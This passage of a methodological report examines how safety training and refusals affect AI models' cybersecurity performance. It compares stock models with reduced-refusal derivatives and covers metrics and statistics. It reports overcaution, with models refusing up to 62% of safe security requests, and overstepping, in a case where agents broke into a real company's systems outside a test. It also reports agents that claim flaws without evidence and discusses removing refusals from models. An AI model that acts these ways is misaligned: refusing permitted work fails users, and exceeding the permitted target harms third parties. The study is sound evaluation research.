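Counting only the models' refusals would give a rate of 2.3% and miss most of the lost help. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused none of these 50 questions itself, but it gave limited help on ten and its provider blocked another ten. GPT-5.6 Sol also did most of the labelling, which is a weakness of the study, although three experts confirmed all 200 of the labels they reviewed. A "full" answer in this study means only that the model supplied what the user asked for, since nobody tested whether it worked.

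Refusals are far more common when models work on vulnerable software. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks built from software with known flaws. Each task has three phases, in which the model explains the flaw, demonstrates it with a minimal input, and turns it into a working attack. The paper treats explanations as safe and attacks as risky. For demonstrations, three security experts rated how far a correct answer would bring someone towards an attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models seldom refused anything.

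In about 18% of the pairs of ratings, one expert scored the request as safe and the other scored it as risky. Some of the "safe" requests were therefore debatable, but this could hardly explain refusal rates as high as 62%. The difference from the forum questions more likely comes from the type of request, since explaining a security concept on a forum is further from an attack than searching a real program for a flaw. The two studies also tested different sets of models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the type of request.

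Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. They asked agents to attack harmless practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. Refusal rates ran from 3% for Nemotron Super 120B to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex. These refusals may not have been mistakes, because an agent that believed it was attacking the real website had good reason to refuse.

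*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused permitted offensive testing in two or three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the refusal rate reliably, and the authors work for a company that develops competing security models.

All of these studies compare finished products from different developers, so they can help a security team choose a model but cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

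### Coverage, answer quality and end-to-end utility

To combine willingness and skill in one score without losing sight of either, testers can use a formula that Li and colleagues apply in their study of stock models and derivatives:

**End-to-end utility = coverage × answer quality**

**Coverage** is the fraction of tasks that produced a usable answer. **Answer quality** is the average score of the usable answers. Their product, **end-to-end utility**, is the average score over all tasks, with zero for each task that produced no usable answer.

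Suppose a tester gives 100 tasks to a stock model and to a reduced-refusal derivative made from it. The numbers are invented.

| | Stock model | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers (coverage) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Correct among its own answers (answer quality) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Correct among all tasks (end-to-end utility) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
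| Correct among the 60 tasks both answered | 30 of 60 (50%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Correct among the 40 tasks only the derivative answered | – | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The stock model scores higher on answer quality alone, at 50% against 40%, but the two percentages come from different sets of tasks, so the gap is not evidence that the alteration damaged the derivative. On the 60 tasks that both models answered, the derivative did slightly better, with 32 correct to the stock model's 30. The derivative's average is lower because it also attempted 40 harder tasks that the stock model refused, and got only 20% of them right.

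This is a **selection effect**, because the stock model's refusals determine which tasks count toward its quality score. Security tests are especially prone to it. The tasks that most resemble attacks, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, are often harder than naming the type of flaw, so refusing them can inflate the score. If a model instead refuses easy questions because of alarming vocabulary, its score will look too low, since the remaining tasks are harder than average.

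The remedy is to compare the models on the tasks that both answered, and to report coverage next to the result. A small difference may still be due to chance. Suppose that both models got 24 of the shared tasks right, only the stock model got another 6 right, and only the derivative got another 8 right. An 8 to 6 split on the 14 tasks where they differ is about what coin tosses would produce, so this example gives no good evidence that the derivative is more skilled. Eight points of its ten-point lead in end-to-end utility come from tasks that the stock model refused.

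The shared tasks also can't show how well the stock model would have done on the tasks it refused. It might have got none of those 40 right, or all of them, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The derivative's 8 correct answers on those tasks suggest about 38%, but only if the alteration changed the model's willingness to answer without changing its skill.

The same arithmetic applies when something other than a refusal prevents a usable result. In *P2Patch* (2026), a study of agents that repair software flaws, GPT-5.6-luna produced an accepted repair for 66 of 101 flaws. Those 66 repairs averaged 0.909 on one measure of how well they held up in further tests. The average over all 101 flaws, with failures counted as zero, was 0.594. *P2Patch* reports both figures and calls the second "intention-to-treat" scoring, a term from medicine for counting every patient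 assigned to a treatment, including those who stop taking it.

Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a usable answer. Suppose 10 of the stock model's 40 refusals were really vague answers that solved nothing. If the tester counts them as usable but wrong, coverage rises from 60% to 70% and answer quality falls from 50% to 43%. End-to-end utility stays at 30% unless the tester gives vague answers partial credit. End-to-end utility is therefore the safest of the three numbers to compare across studies that define "usable" differently. Coverage and answer quality mean little unless the tester also publishes the definition.

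Jones and colleagues multiply an agent's success rate in one set of runs by the share of tasks it did not refuse in another set, where the servers had real addresses. This gives the true success rate only if refusals are unrelated to task difficulty. In the invented example, a stock model able to solve 38 of the 100 tasks would score 38% × 60%, or 23%, although it solved 30%. The product is too low because the model refused the harder tasks.

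### What to record when the model is an agent

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers a single question, so its refusal rate alone can be a misleading measure of how useful it is. Jones and colleagues found that Nemotron Super 120B had the lowest refusal rate of the eight models they tested, at 3%, but a utility of only 2%. They attributed this to weak general skill as an agent, such as badly formed tool calls and stopping too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a refusal rate of 13% but a utility of 74%.

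At a minimum, testers of security agents need to distinguish the following outcomes.

| Outcome | When the label applies |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task or a necessary step |
| Provider block | The service stops the request and the model writes no answer |
| Tool failure | The harness cannot run the agent's command, or a tool breaks |
| Early stop or exhausted budget | The agent gives up, or reaches its limit on time or text, before finishing |
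| Unsupported claim | The agent reports a flaw, a break-in or a repair without evidence for it |
| Unsafe action | The agent leaves the permitted target or causes damage |
| Wrong result | The agent finishes, but the result fails the test |
| Correct result | The result passes the test |

Tool failures can distort a comparison between a stock model and its derivative because the alteration might make the derivative worse at producing the exact format that tool calls require. The derivative would then finish fewer tasks for a reason unrelated to refusals or security knowledge. The tester also has to check whether the harness, rather than the model, caused a failure.

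Runs that end without a result should stay in the total. Saebo and colleagues count refusals and exhausted budgets as failures when they calculate utility. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code generation, separately records for each output whether the model refused, whether it produced complete code, whether the syntax was valid, and what each of three security scanners found. With these records, other researchers can recalculate the scores under a different definition of a usable answer.

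Unsupported claims are easy to mistake for successes because a confident report of a flaw looks much the same whether or not the flaw exists. Dahiya and colleagues group findings that are unusable to a security team into several categories: issues with no security relevance, intended behaviour, risks that nobody could exploit in practice, side effects of the test setup, and duplicates. Separating these categories helps because each problem needs a different remedy.

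A test needs harmless code as well as vulnerable code. In the same paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92.3% of the vulnerable samples but also flagged 43.1% of the harmless ones. A test with only vulnerable code would have missed these false alarms. Such a test could also distort a comparison with a derivative, because a model that had only become more likely to call code vulnerable would appear better at finding flaws.

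Where possible, the tester should check a claim by running a test. Saebo and colleagues save the agent's demonstration of a flaw and replay it, requiring that it work on the vulnerable program and fail on a repaired version. This rules out inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason, and it does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

Testers should record unsafe actions separately because an agent can take one and still get the right result. During the July 2026 evaluation described earlier, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. A scoring program that checks only the final answer would give full marks to an agent that got it this way. If derivatives take such actions more often, some of their additional successes may be ones that no employer would accept. Testers should report successes with and without the runs that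 include unsafe actions.

An agent may refuse one step and continue with the rest, or refuse after an hour of useful work. A single label for the whole run would hide these differences, so the tester should record where the agent refused and whether it recovered. In David and Gervais's suite, for example, an agent could locate a flaw but decline to prove that it can be triggered.

Leaving out runs that were halted by refusals brings back the selection problem. Dahiya and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 from one set of complete runs because it kept classifying the testing as a security risk and halting partway through. Their published comparison for that set therefore has no score for the model that refusals affected most. Counting its halted runs as zeros would have shown readers how much refusals lowered its score.

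## Why a stock model and an uncensored model differ in more than safety training

A reduced-refusal derivative may solve more security tasks than its stock model because it refuses less. But it may also have learned from extra training data, or its output may suit the harness better. These last two are **confounders**, differences other than safety training that could also explain a gap in scores.

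### Differences between the models

Family and size are the most obvious confounders. A model with more weights, or with more source code in its pretraining text, will probably find more flaws regardless of how often it refuses. Choosing two models with similar general ability doesn't fix this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found that models with similar general scores had different safety scores depending on which organisation made them. After adjusting for capability, the organisation's effect was 0.34 on one safety measure and 0.57 on another, on a scale where 0 means that organisations don't differ and 1 means that they account for all the remaining variation. The audit measured safety rather than security skill, but developers could differ just as much in how well they prepare models for security work.

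Extra fine-tuning data can affect a comparison even within one model family. A derivative trained on worked security exercises may score higher because of that extra training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, mentioned earlier, is an example. Adding mostly casual conversation may instead make a derivative worse at reading code. With a public derivative, the tester may have no list of the training data and no way to check whether it overlaps with the test.

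Altering a model's weights can also change abilities unrelated to refusal. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found that two ways of removing refusals cut general helpfulness by 13.4% and 2.2% on average. Damage like this lowers the uncensored model's security score, so a tester would underestimate how much safety training reduces security capability.

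The side effects can also be favourable. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that many copies of large pretrained models did better on a given task after random changes to their weights, though the changes that helped most on one task hurt performance on others. A derivative could therefore score higher on a security test by accident.

### Differences in how the models run

**Quantization** means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 31 billion weights takes up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes the model's output, and its effect on code varies between studies. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the software packages that models told users to install. Among the packages that existed, 8-bit quantization made little difference to the share with known vulnerabilities, but 4-bit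 quantization raised it considerably, especially in larger models. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), quantized models generally tolerated a wider range of noise than the full-precision originals when writing code. Two files with the same nominal precision may also behave differently, because there are several ways to quantize a model to 4 bits. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) compares six of them.

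The paired studies of stock models and derivatives controlled for this to different degrees. Li and colleagues ran both versions of Google's Gemma in the same 4-bit format, on the same server program and with the same limit on text length. David and Gervais matched the quantization level where they could, but in their Qwen pair and the smaller of their two Gemma pairs, different publishers had prepared the stock and derivative files. The safest method is to obtain both models at full precision and quantize them with the same program.

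The **chat template**, the set of markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin, can also differ. With the wrong template, the model receives text in a form it seldom saw in training, and its answers or tool calls may be malformed. David and Gervais measured the effect of tool-call format by running ten of their tasks under two versions of the harness, with five runs per task. The strict version accepted only correctly formatted commands. The tolerant version listed the available files in advance, replaced a repeated request for that list with a request to read a relevant file, and repaired two common formatting errors.

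| Harness | Model | Runs that failed because of tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stock Gemma 4 31B | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Strict | Derivative | 1 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Tolerant | Stock Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Tolerant | Derivative | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The stock model's score of zero under the strict harness doesn't measure its security skill, because the model never got past the interface. The tolerant harness removed that obstacle and the stock model still solved nothing, so tool format can't fully explain the gap. But changing the harness doubled the gap, from 10 percentage points to 20, even though both models stayed the same.

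A **system prompt**, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message, can affect both refusals and answer quality. A hosted product may have one that the tester can't see, and the maker of a derivative may recommend one that discourages refusals. Giving both models the same prompt removes this difference, but the result may hold only for that prompt. Li and colleagues found that rewording a request could reverse which version of Gemma was better at naming weakness classes.

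The **reasoning budget**, the amount of text a model may produce while working on a task, matters a great deal for security agents. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reports that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used per attempt:

**success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)**

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. If b were 3, a derivative with four times its stock model's budget would gain 6 points from the budget alone.

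The measured gap between a stock model and its derivative may depend on the token budget, even when both models get the same one. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's measured rate of progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a stock model and its derivative also differ in how well they use extra tokens, a test at one budget could miss most of the gap or exaggerate it, so testers should compare them at two or more budgets.

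If a tester runs the stock model through a developer's service and the derivative on a local machine, safeguard filters and rerouting confound the comparison, because the stock model's score also reflects blocked requests and other models' answers. Developers sometimes test without filters, as in the evaluation that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes, so their results are hard to compare with those of outside testers. Li and colleagues avoided filters and rerouting by running both versions locally, but their results don't measure how filters would change the gap in a deployed product.

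### Derivatives chosen for their scores

A person who makes several derivatives will probably publish the one that tested best, and testers may then choose among published derivatives by their scores. Both steps favour derivatives that scored well by luck. Suppose someone makes 20 derivatives that all have a true success rate of 10%, the same as the stock model, and tests each on 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 16% on average, but the derivative that achieved it will average about 10% on new tasks.

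The remedy is to choose the derivative using one set of tasks and compare it with the stock model on another. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with copies whose weights had been randomly changed. It sampled 300 copies, kept the 20 that scored best on a selection set, and tested those 20 on separate problems. On a school mathematics test, it found copies that beat the original for 12 of 18 models. For three other behaviours, it found none for any model.

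Testing on new tasks removes gains that came from luck, but it doesn't show what caused the real ones. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains without changing any weights. The method randomly changes the scores a model assigns to possible next words, selects the variants that do best, and has them vote on the answer. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the variants had altered weights. The result doesn't rule out useful variants near the original weights, but it makes it hard to attribute the gain to the weight changes. With either method, someone who tries many variants and keeps the best can raise a score by more than ten points without teaching the model anything about security or changing how often it refuses.

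### What each comparison can establish

The table lists four kinds of comparison, from weakest to strongest evidence about safety training.

| Comparison | What a gap in scores shows | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different families | Which model does better on the test | Size, pretraining data, the rest of post-training, and filters if either model is hosted |
| A stock model and its derivative | How the altered version differs from the original | Side effects, extra data, file conversion, selection, and skill lost before the alteration |
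| A developer's production and helpful-only versions | Roughly what the developer's safety measures do | Undisclosed differences in training, and filters if the production version runs with them |
| One checkpoint trained with and without safety data | What that safety data did to that model | What replaced the safety data, chance differences between training runs, and whether other models would react the same way |

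A **same-lineage comparison** tests a stock model against a derivative made from it, under the same settings. This removes the differences in architecture and pretraining that make the first design weak. It does not perfectly isolate the effect of safety training, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section. The maker of their Gemma derivative altered the model, then quantized it and converted the file. Li and colleagues tested the result as released, so their scores reflect all of those steps. They therefore overstate the comparison when they list a controlled study that "varies only safety state" among their contributions.

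A helpful-only model should be better evidence than a derivative, but how much better depends on how well the developer documented its differences from the production model. If the developer branched off the helpful-only version early and kept improving the production version, those improvements could hide a loss from safety training. A well-documented same-lineage test may therefore be more informative than a developer's report that gives two scores without explaining how the versions differ.

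Training one checkpoint both with and without safety data produces the closest match to the missing model described earlier. But two training runs on identical data can produce models with somewhat different skills, because the order of the examples is partly random. Researchers should therefore train several copies under each condition, which is affordable mainly with small models. Such experiments exist, but they can't establish how much security capability a leading commercial model loses from its own safety training.

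### Subtracting the change on ordinary tasks

Testers who have only a derivative can still separate a change in security performance from a general change. They need **control tasks**, which are ordinary tasks without security content, such as fixing a date calculation. If the derivative improves on these as much as on security tasks, the improvement isn't specific to security. The calculation is called **difference-in-differences**:

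**security-specific effect = (derivative − stock on security tasks) − (derivative − stock on control tasks)**

Suppose a stock model solves 10% of the security tasks and scores 50% on ordinary coding, while its uncensored derivative solves 24% of the security tasks and scores 64% on coding. The security-specific effect is (24 − 10) − (64 − 50) = 0 percentage points. Without the coding scores, the 14-point security gain could be mistaken for evidence that safety training was suppressing security skill.

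A result of zero doesn't prove that safety training had no effect on security. A safety tax would lower both security and coding scores, and if the alteration undid it, both would recover. The subtraction would remove that recovery too. Zero means only that the test found no change specific to security. It doesn't show whether the general change came from refusals, added training data or something else.

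The control tasks have to resemble the security tasks in everything except their content. If the security tasks require an agent to read files and run commands, but the control tasks are single questions, an uncensored model that is better than the stock model at using tools will appear to have a security-specific advantage. Control tasks should also use the same harness and limits, and require answers of similar length.

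David and Gervais set four conditions for attributing a gap between a stock model and its uncensored derivative to a security-specific effect of safety training. The derivative must succeed more often, and the stock model must refuse more or leave out more security-specific work. The records must also show that the stock model fell behind at necessary security steps, rather than through general planning or tool failures. Finally, there must be no comparable gap on ordinary coding tasks, which serve as controls. Their Gemma pairs failed this last condition because the derivatives were also much better at ordinary coding.

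### Why scores near zero cause trouble

Difference-in-differences assumes that a general improvement would add the same number of percentage points to both kinds of task. There is no strong reason to expect this when the stock model solves 10% of one kind and 50% of the other. The invented example gives three different answers on three reasonable scales:

| Scale | Security, 10% to 24% | Coding, 50% to 64% | Apparent security-specific effect |
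|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 14 | 14 | None |
| Odds of success (successes divided by failures) | Multiplied by 2.84 | Multiplied by 1.78 | Positive |
| Share of the stock model's failures removed | 16% | 28% | Negative |

The scores are the same in every row, so more data would not settle the disagreement. The tester has to decide what counts as an equal improvement on easy and hard tasks.

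The problem is worst when a score is almost zero. In the larger of David and Gervais's Gemma pairs, the stock model succeeded in 1 of 150 security runs and the derivative in 21, so the derivative's success rate was 21 times as high. One more success for the stock model would have halved that ratio to 10.5 but narrowed the gap by only 0.7 percentage points. In the smaller pair, the stock model had no successes, so the ratio is undefined.

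A score of zero also can't go any lower. If an alteration damaged both the security and coding skills of a model that already failed every security task, its security score would stay at zero while its score on easier coding tasks fell. Subtracting the coding change from the security change would then give a positive security-specific effect, even though the alteration had only damaged the model.

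The tester can make the choice of scale matter much less by picking control tasks on which the stock model scores about as well as it does on the security tasks, for example 10% on both. Partial credit, such as for finding the right file before naming the right function, can also raise scores that are near zero. If the starting scores still differ widely, the tester should report the effect on more than one scale and treat the result as unresolved if the effect changes sign between scales.

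### Random alterations as a control

Control tasks can't show whether a derivative's gain depends on the specific alteration its maker chose. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) found that a random alteration sometimes matched the targeted one. A same-lineage test therefore needs a **random control**, a copy of the stock model with random changes of similar size. If this copy improves as much as the derivative, the derivative's gain is not evidence about the effect of refusals.

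One random copy isn't enough, because it might be unusually good or bad. If a tester makes 19 random copies and the derivative is no different from them, the derivative has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of beating them all. The random copies need the same quantization, template and harness as the derivative, and the tester has to report the results for all of them, not just the best or worst.

### Whether a gap could be due to chance

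Both models should attempt the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. With n independent tasks, the standard error of the average difference is then the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by √n. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. For the gap between two of the models, the standard error was 1.57 percentage points when the analysis ignored which answers belonged to the same question, and 1.30 when it paired them. Without pairing, a tester would need nearly 50% more questions for the same precision.

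For pass or fail results, the usual method is **McNemar's test**, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. The test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two models passed. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been passed by either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For the 8 to 6 split in the earlier example of shared tasks, it is 0.79.

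McNemar's test compares the two models' end-to-end utility if the tester includes every task and counts refusals as failures. If the tester includes only the tasks that both models answered, the test compares the quality of their answers.

Agents and chat models give different answers on different attempts, so each task needs several runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues used a single seed and a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show how much scores vary in normal use. Mandujano Reyes advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation, and recommends testing at the temperature users will have.

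However, repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, states that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related results. Mandujano Reyes traces a similar figure to reading and multilingual tests, where the related results were questions on the same material. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs.

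In David and Gervais's agent study, the derivative in the smaller Gemma pair succeeded in 16 of 150 runs and the stock model in none. Treating every run as independent gives a McNemar p-value of 0.00003, but the 150 runs were five attempts at each of 30 tasks. When the researchers compared the models by task, the p-value rose to 0.0315. That is about what would result if all 16 successes came from six tasks, because if each task were equally likely to favour either model, all six would favour the same one with a probability of 2 in 64. For the larger pair, the p-value rose from 0.00001 to 0.0236. More seeds would have measured performance on those 30 tasks more precisely, but testing whether the advantage extends to other tasks would require adding tasks.

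A p-value doesn't show how large an effect might be, so testers should also report a 95% interval for the gap. They can calculate one with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap for each of thousands of draws. Whenever a task is drawn, all of its runs have to be included.

A difference-in-differences estimate has a wider interval than a single gap because it combines the uncertainty of two gaps. Suppose the invented case had 100 tasks of each kind. On the security tasks, the derivative alone passed 18 and the stock model alone passed 4. On the coding tasks, those counts were 22 and 8. Both 14-point gains are hard to explain by chance, with McNemar p-values of 0.004 and 0.016. But the 95% interval for the security-specific effect runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points, so the estimate of zero is compatible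 with a large effect in either direction. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

Testers who compare many models, task types and prompt wordings will also find some gaps by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. Without a correction, at least one of the six possible pairs appeared to differ in 19.2% of the simulations, although the intended error rate was 5%. The **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%. In his test of six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. **Holm's method** gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the full Bonferroni threshold, then loosens the threshold for each larger p-value and stops at the first one that fails.

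David and Gervais tested four model pairs on security success, so a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Neither Gemma pair meets that threshold when the comparison is by task, and Holm's method gives the same result. Both pairs do meet it on a separate measure of how well agents supported their findings with evidence from the code. The Gemma derivatives' advantage in gathering evidence is therefore better established than their advantage in completing tasks.

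## Testing one model before and after safety training

The closest match to the missing model is the same checkpoint just before safety training, because it shares everything up to that point with the trained version. Researchers train a copy of the checkpoint on safety data, give both versions the same test and calculate:

**change = score after safety training − score before**

A safety tax is a drop in a model's score after safety training. If the score falls from 60% to 53%, the tax is 7 percentage points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero when the score rises, so averaging the tax across tests can overstate the overall loss. If chance raises one test score by 3 points and lowers another by 3, the average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.5 points.

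The safety-trained copy has also had more training overall. To isolate the effect of the safety content, researchers would need a third copy trained on the same number of harmless examples, with answers of similar length.

### The first large losses

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, March 2025) applied this design to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It used three models with 32 billion weights: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Other teams had made all three by training the same Qwen model to reason, which improved its mathematics and science but also made it more willing to answer harmful questions.

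Huang and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, once with each of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a plain refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought that work through the request before the answer. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, in percent.

| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
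|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average of the three | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful questions that got a harmful answer | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score by 30.9 points, and training on SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. The original Qwen model averaged 40.8 on the same tests, so about ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal removed all the model's gains from reasoning training. On GPQA, the only reasoning test reported for the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6.

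SafeChain lowered the models' GPQA scores less than DirectRefusal did, but it also improved their safety less. DeepSeek lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, but it still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of harmful questions, down from 50.7%. LIMO lost 8.1 points and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. A tester who looked only at the drop in GPQA scores would have preferred SafeChain and missed how little it improved safety.

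Training on short refusals may do more damage for either of two reasons. A model trained on the same brief reasoning a thousand times may stop reasoning at length about mathematics too. Or the damage may depend on how far the safety examples are from the model's own way of writing. Huang and colleagues suggest the second explanation because SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model they tested lost the least. The evidence is weak, since a loss of 1.0 point on GPQA is only two questions out of 198. Their main comparison also has no copy trained on short harmless answers, which would have shown whether brevity alone does the damage.

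### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, to put the safety examples into its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. They then trained s1.1-7B on either the original or the rewritten examples.

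Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and 38.3% on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

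Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples reduced the tax from 39.3 points to 9.1 and lowered safety by about 3 points. The R1-ACT results also weaken the idea that short refusals alone cause the tax. R1-ACT's examples include a reasoned assessment of each request, but in their original wording they produced a tax of 36.7 points, almost as large as DirectRefusal's.

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. Reasoning scores fell as they added examples in the original wording, and recovered as they raised the share of rewritten ones. This supports their explanation and agrees with the Index SLM developers' finding that refusals written by the model itself did less harm than human-written ones. But rewriting also replaces one fixed pattern with many, so some of the benefit could come from variety.

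Even the best rewritten dataset left a loss of 9 points. Some of that loss may be avoidable, because Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively. Developers who train on thousands may be using more than they need.

### Protecting reasoning during training

Sun and colleagues changed the training method as well as the data. They used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o grading each answer on whether the reasoning included an assessment of the request's safety, the text was free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agreed, and the answer was useful. They mixed in mathematics, programming and general questions so that training also covered the model's other skills.

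Their method also checks each training step for conflict. It calculates a gradient for safety, gₛ, and one for reasoning, gᵣ. Each gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights for that goal. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with:

**gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ**

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee holds only for very small steps, and larger steps can still reduce reasoning ability somewhat.

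The researchers tested three DeepSeek models on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. LiveCodeBench and the easier HumanEval are the closest of these to security work because they test programming.

| Model size | Average before | Average after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.9% | 47.4% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 39.8% | 33.7% |
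| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 50.0% | 51.2% |

The average tax is close to zero at all three sizes, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, small gains on other tests offset a 6-point loss on LiveCodeBench. When Sun and colleagues left out the general reasoning data, the same model's LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1%, so that data had been offsetting part of the loss. The results show that a developer can add safety training with little net loss of ability, but they don't measure how much ability the safety data would have removed without the general reasoning data.

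The method had a much larger effect on how often the model refused to answer. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests in three tests of over-refusal. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included harmless examples that the model was supposed to answer. The published reasoning scores seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because that version's safety scores match those in the main results. A model can evidently keep nearly all of its measured ability and still refuse almost half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These refusals would lower its coverage of such requests even if its answer quality did not fall.

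The size of the tax also depends on the model. Training on STAR-1 in its original wording lowered the score of Xie's 7-billion-parameter model by 17.1 points, but lowered that of Sun's 7-billion-parameter model by only 4.0. The two teams used different tests, so the difference between these drops is inexact, but a tax measured on one model is clearly a poor estimate for another.

### The wording of refusals

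Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found almost no difference in ability between models trained on safety examples in different formats. They started from base models, before any instruction tuning, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The safety examples came in three formats: a bare refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", an explanation of the danger without a refusal, or both.

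Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.9% with bare refusals, 53.3% with explanations and 54.1% with both. Mistral-7B averaged 46.2%, 47.7% and 47.1%, respectively. No format was consistently better.

This comparison doesn't contradict the losses that Huang and colleagues found, because Kim and Kim compared the three trained versions with one another, not with a version trained without safety examples. If all three had lost ten points, their averages would still be similar. Their models also didn't reason at length before this training, so they couldn't lose that habit, and the training data had four ordinary instructions for every safety example.

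The format of the training responses affected over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, Llama answered 71% of the questions after training on explanations alone but 39% after training on refusals with explanations. Models trained on explanations alone complied slightly more often with one set of harmful requests (6% instead of 2%).

In one experiment, Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to the training examples that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Models trained with refusals attached to a different word still answered 88% to 90% of these questions. This result makes it more plausible that words such as "exploit" can trigger over-refusal in the same way, though Kim and Kim did not test security terms.

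### The missing security test

These experiments tested models on mathematics, science, general knowledge and ordinary programming. No published experiment appears to score a fixed checkpoint on security tasks before and after training it to refuse harmful requests.

PurpCode comes closest to measuring how safety training changes a model's security capability. Liu and colleagues report that their training preserved both "common security knowledge" and the ability to write code. But it also taught secure programming, which could have made up for knowledge lost through refusal training. A model can also remember security facts and still become worse at finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program.

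The losses on mathematics could underestimate or overestimate the losses on security tasks. Safety data contains requests that resemble security work but few that resemble algebra, so security skill might decline more. But if the damage comes mainly from a model reasoning less, performance might fall less on security tasks that need little reasoning, such as naming a common weakness class. Researchers could test this with little extra work by adding a security test to experiments like Huang's, since the models and both safety datasets are public.

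### Withheld security training

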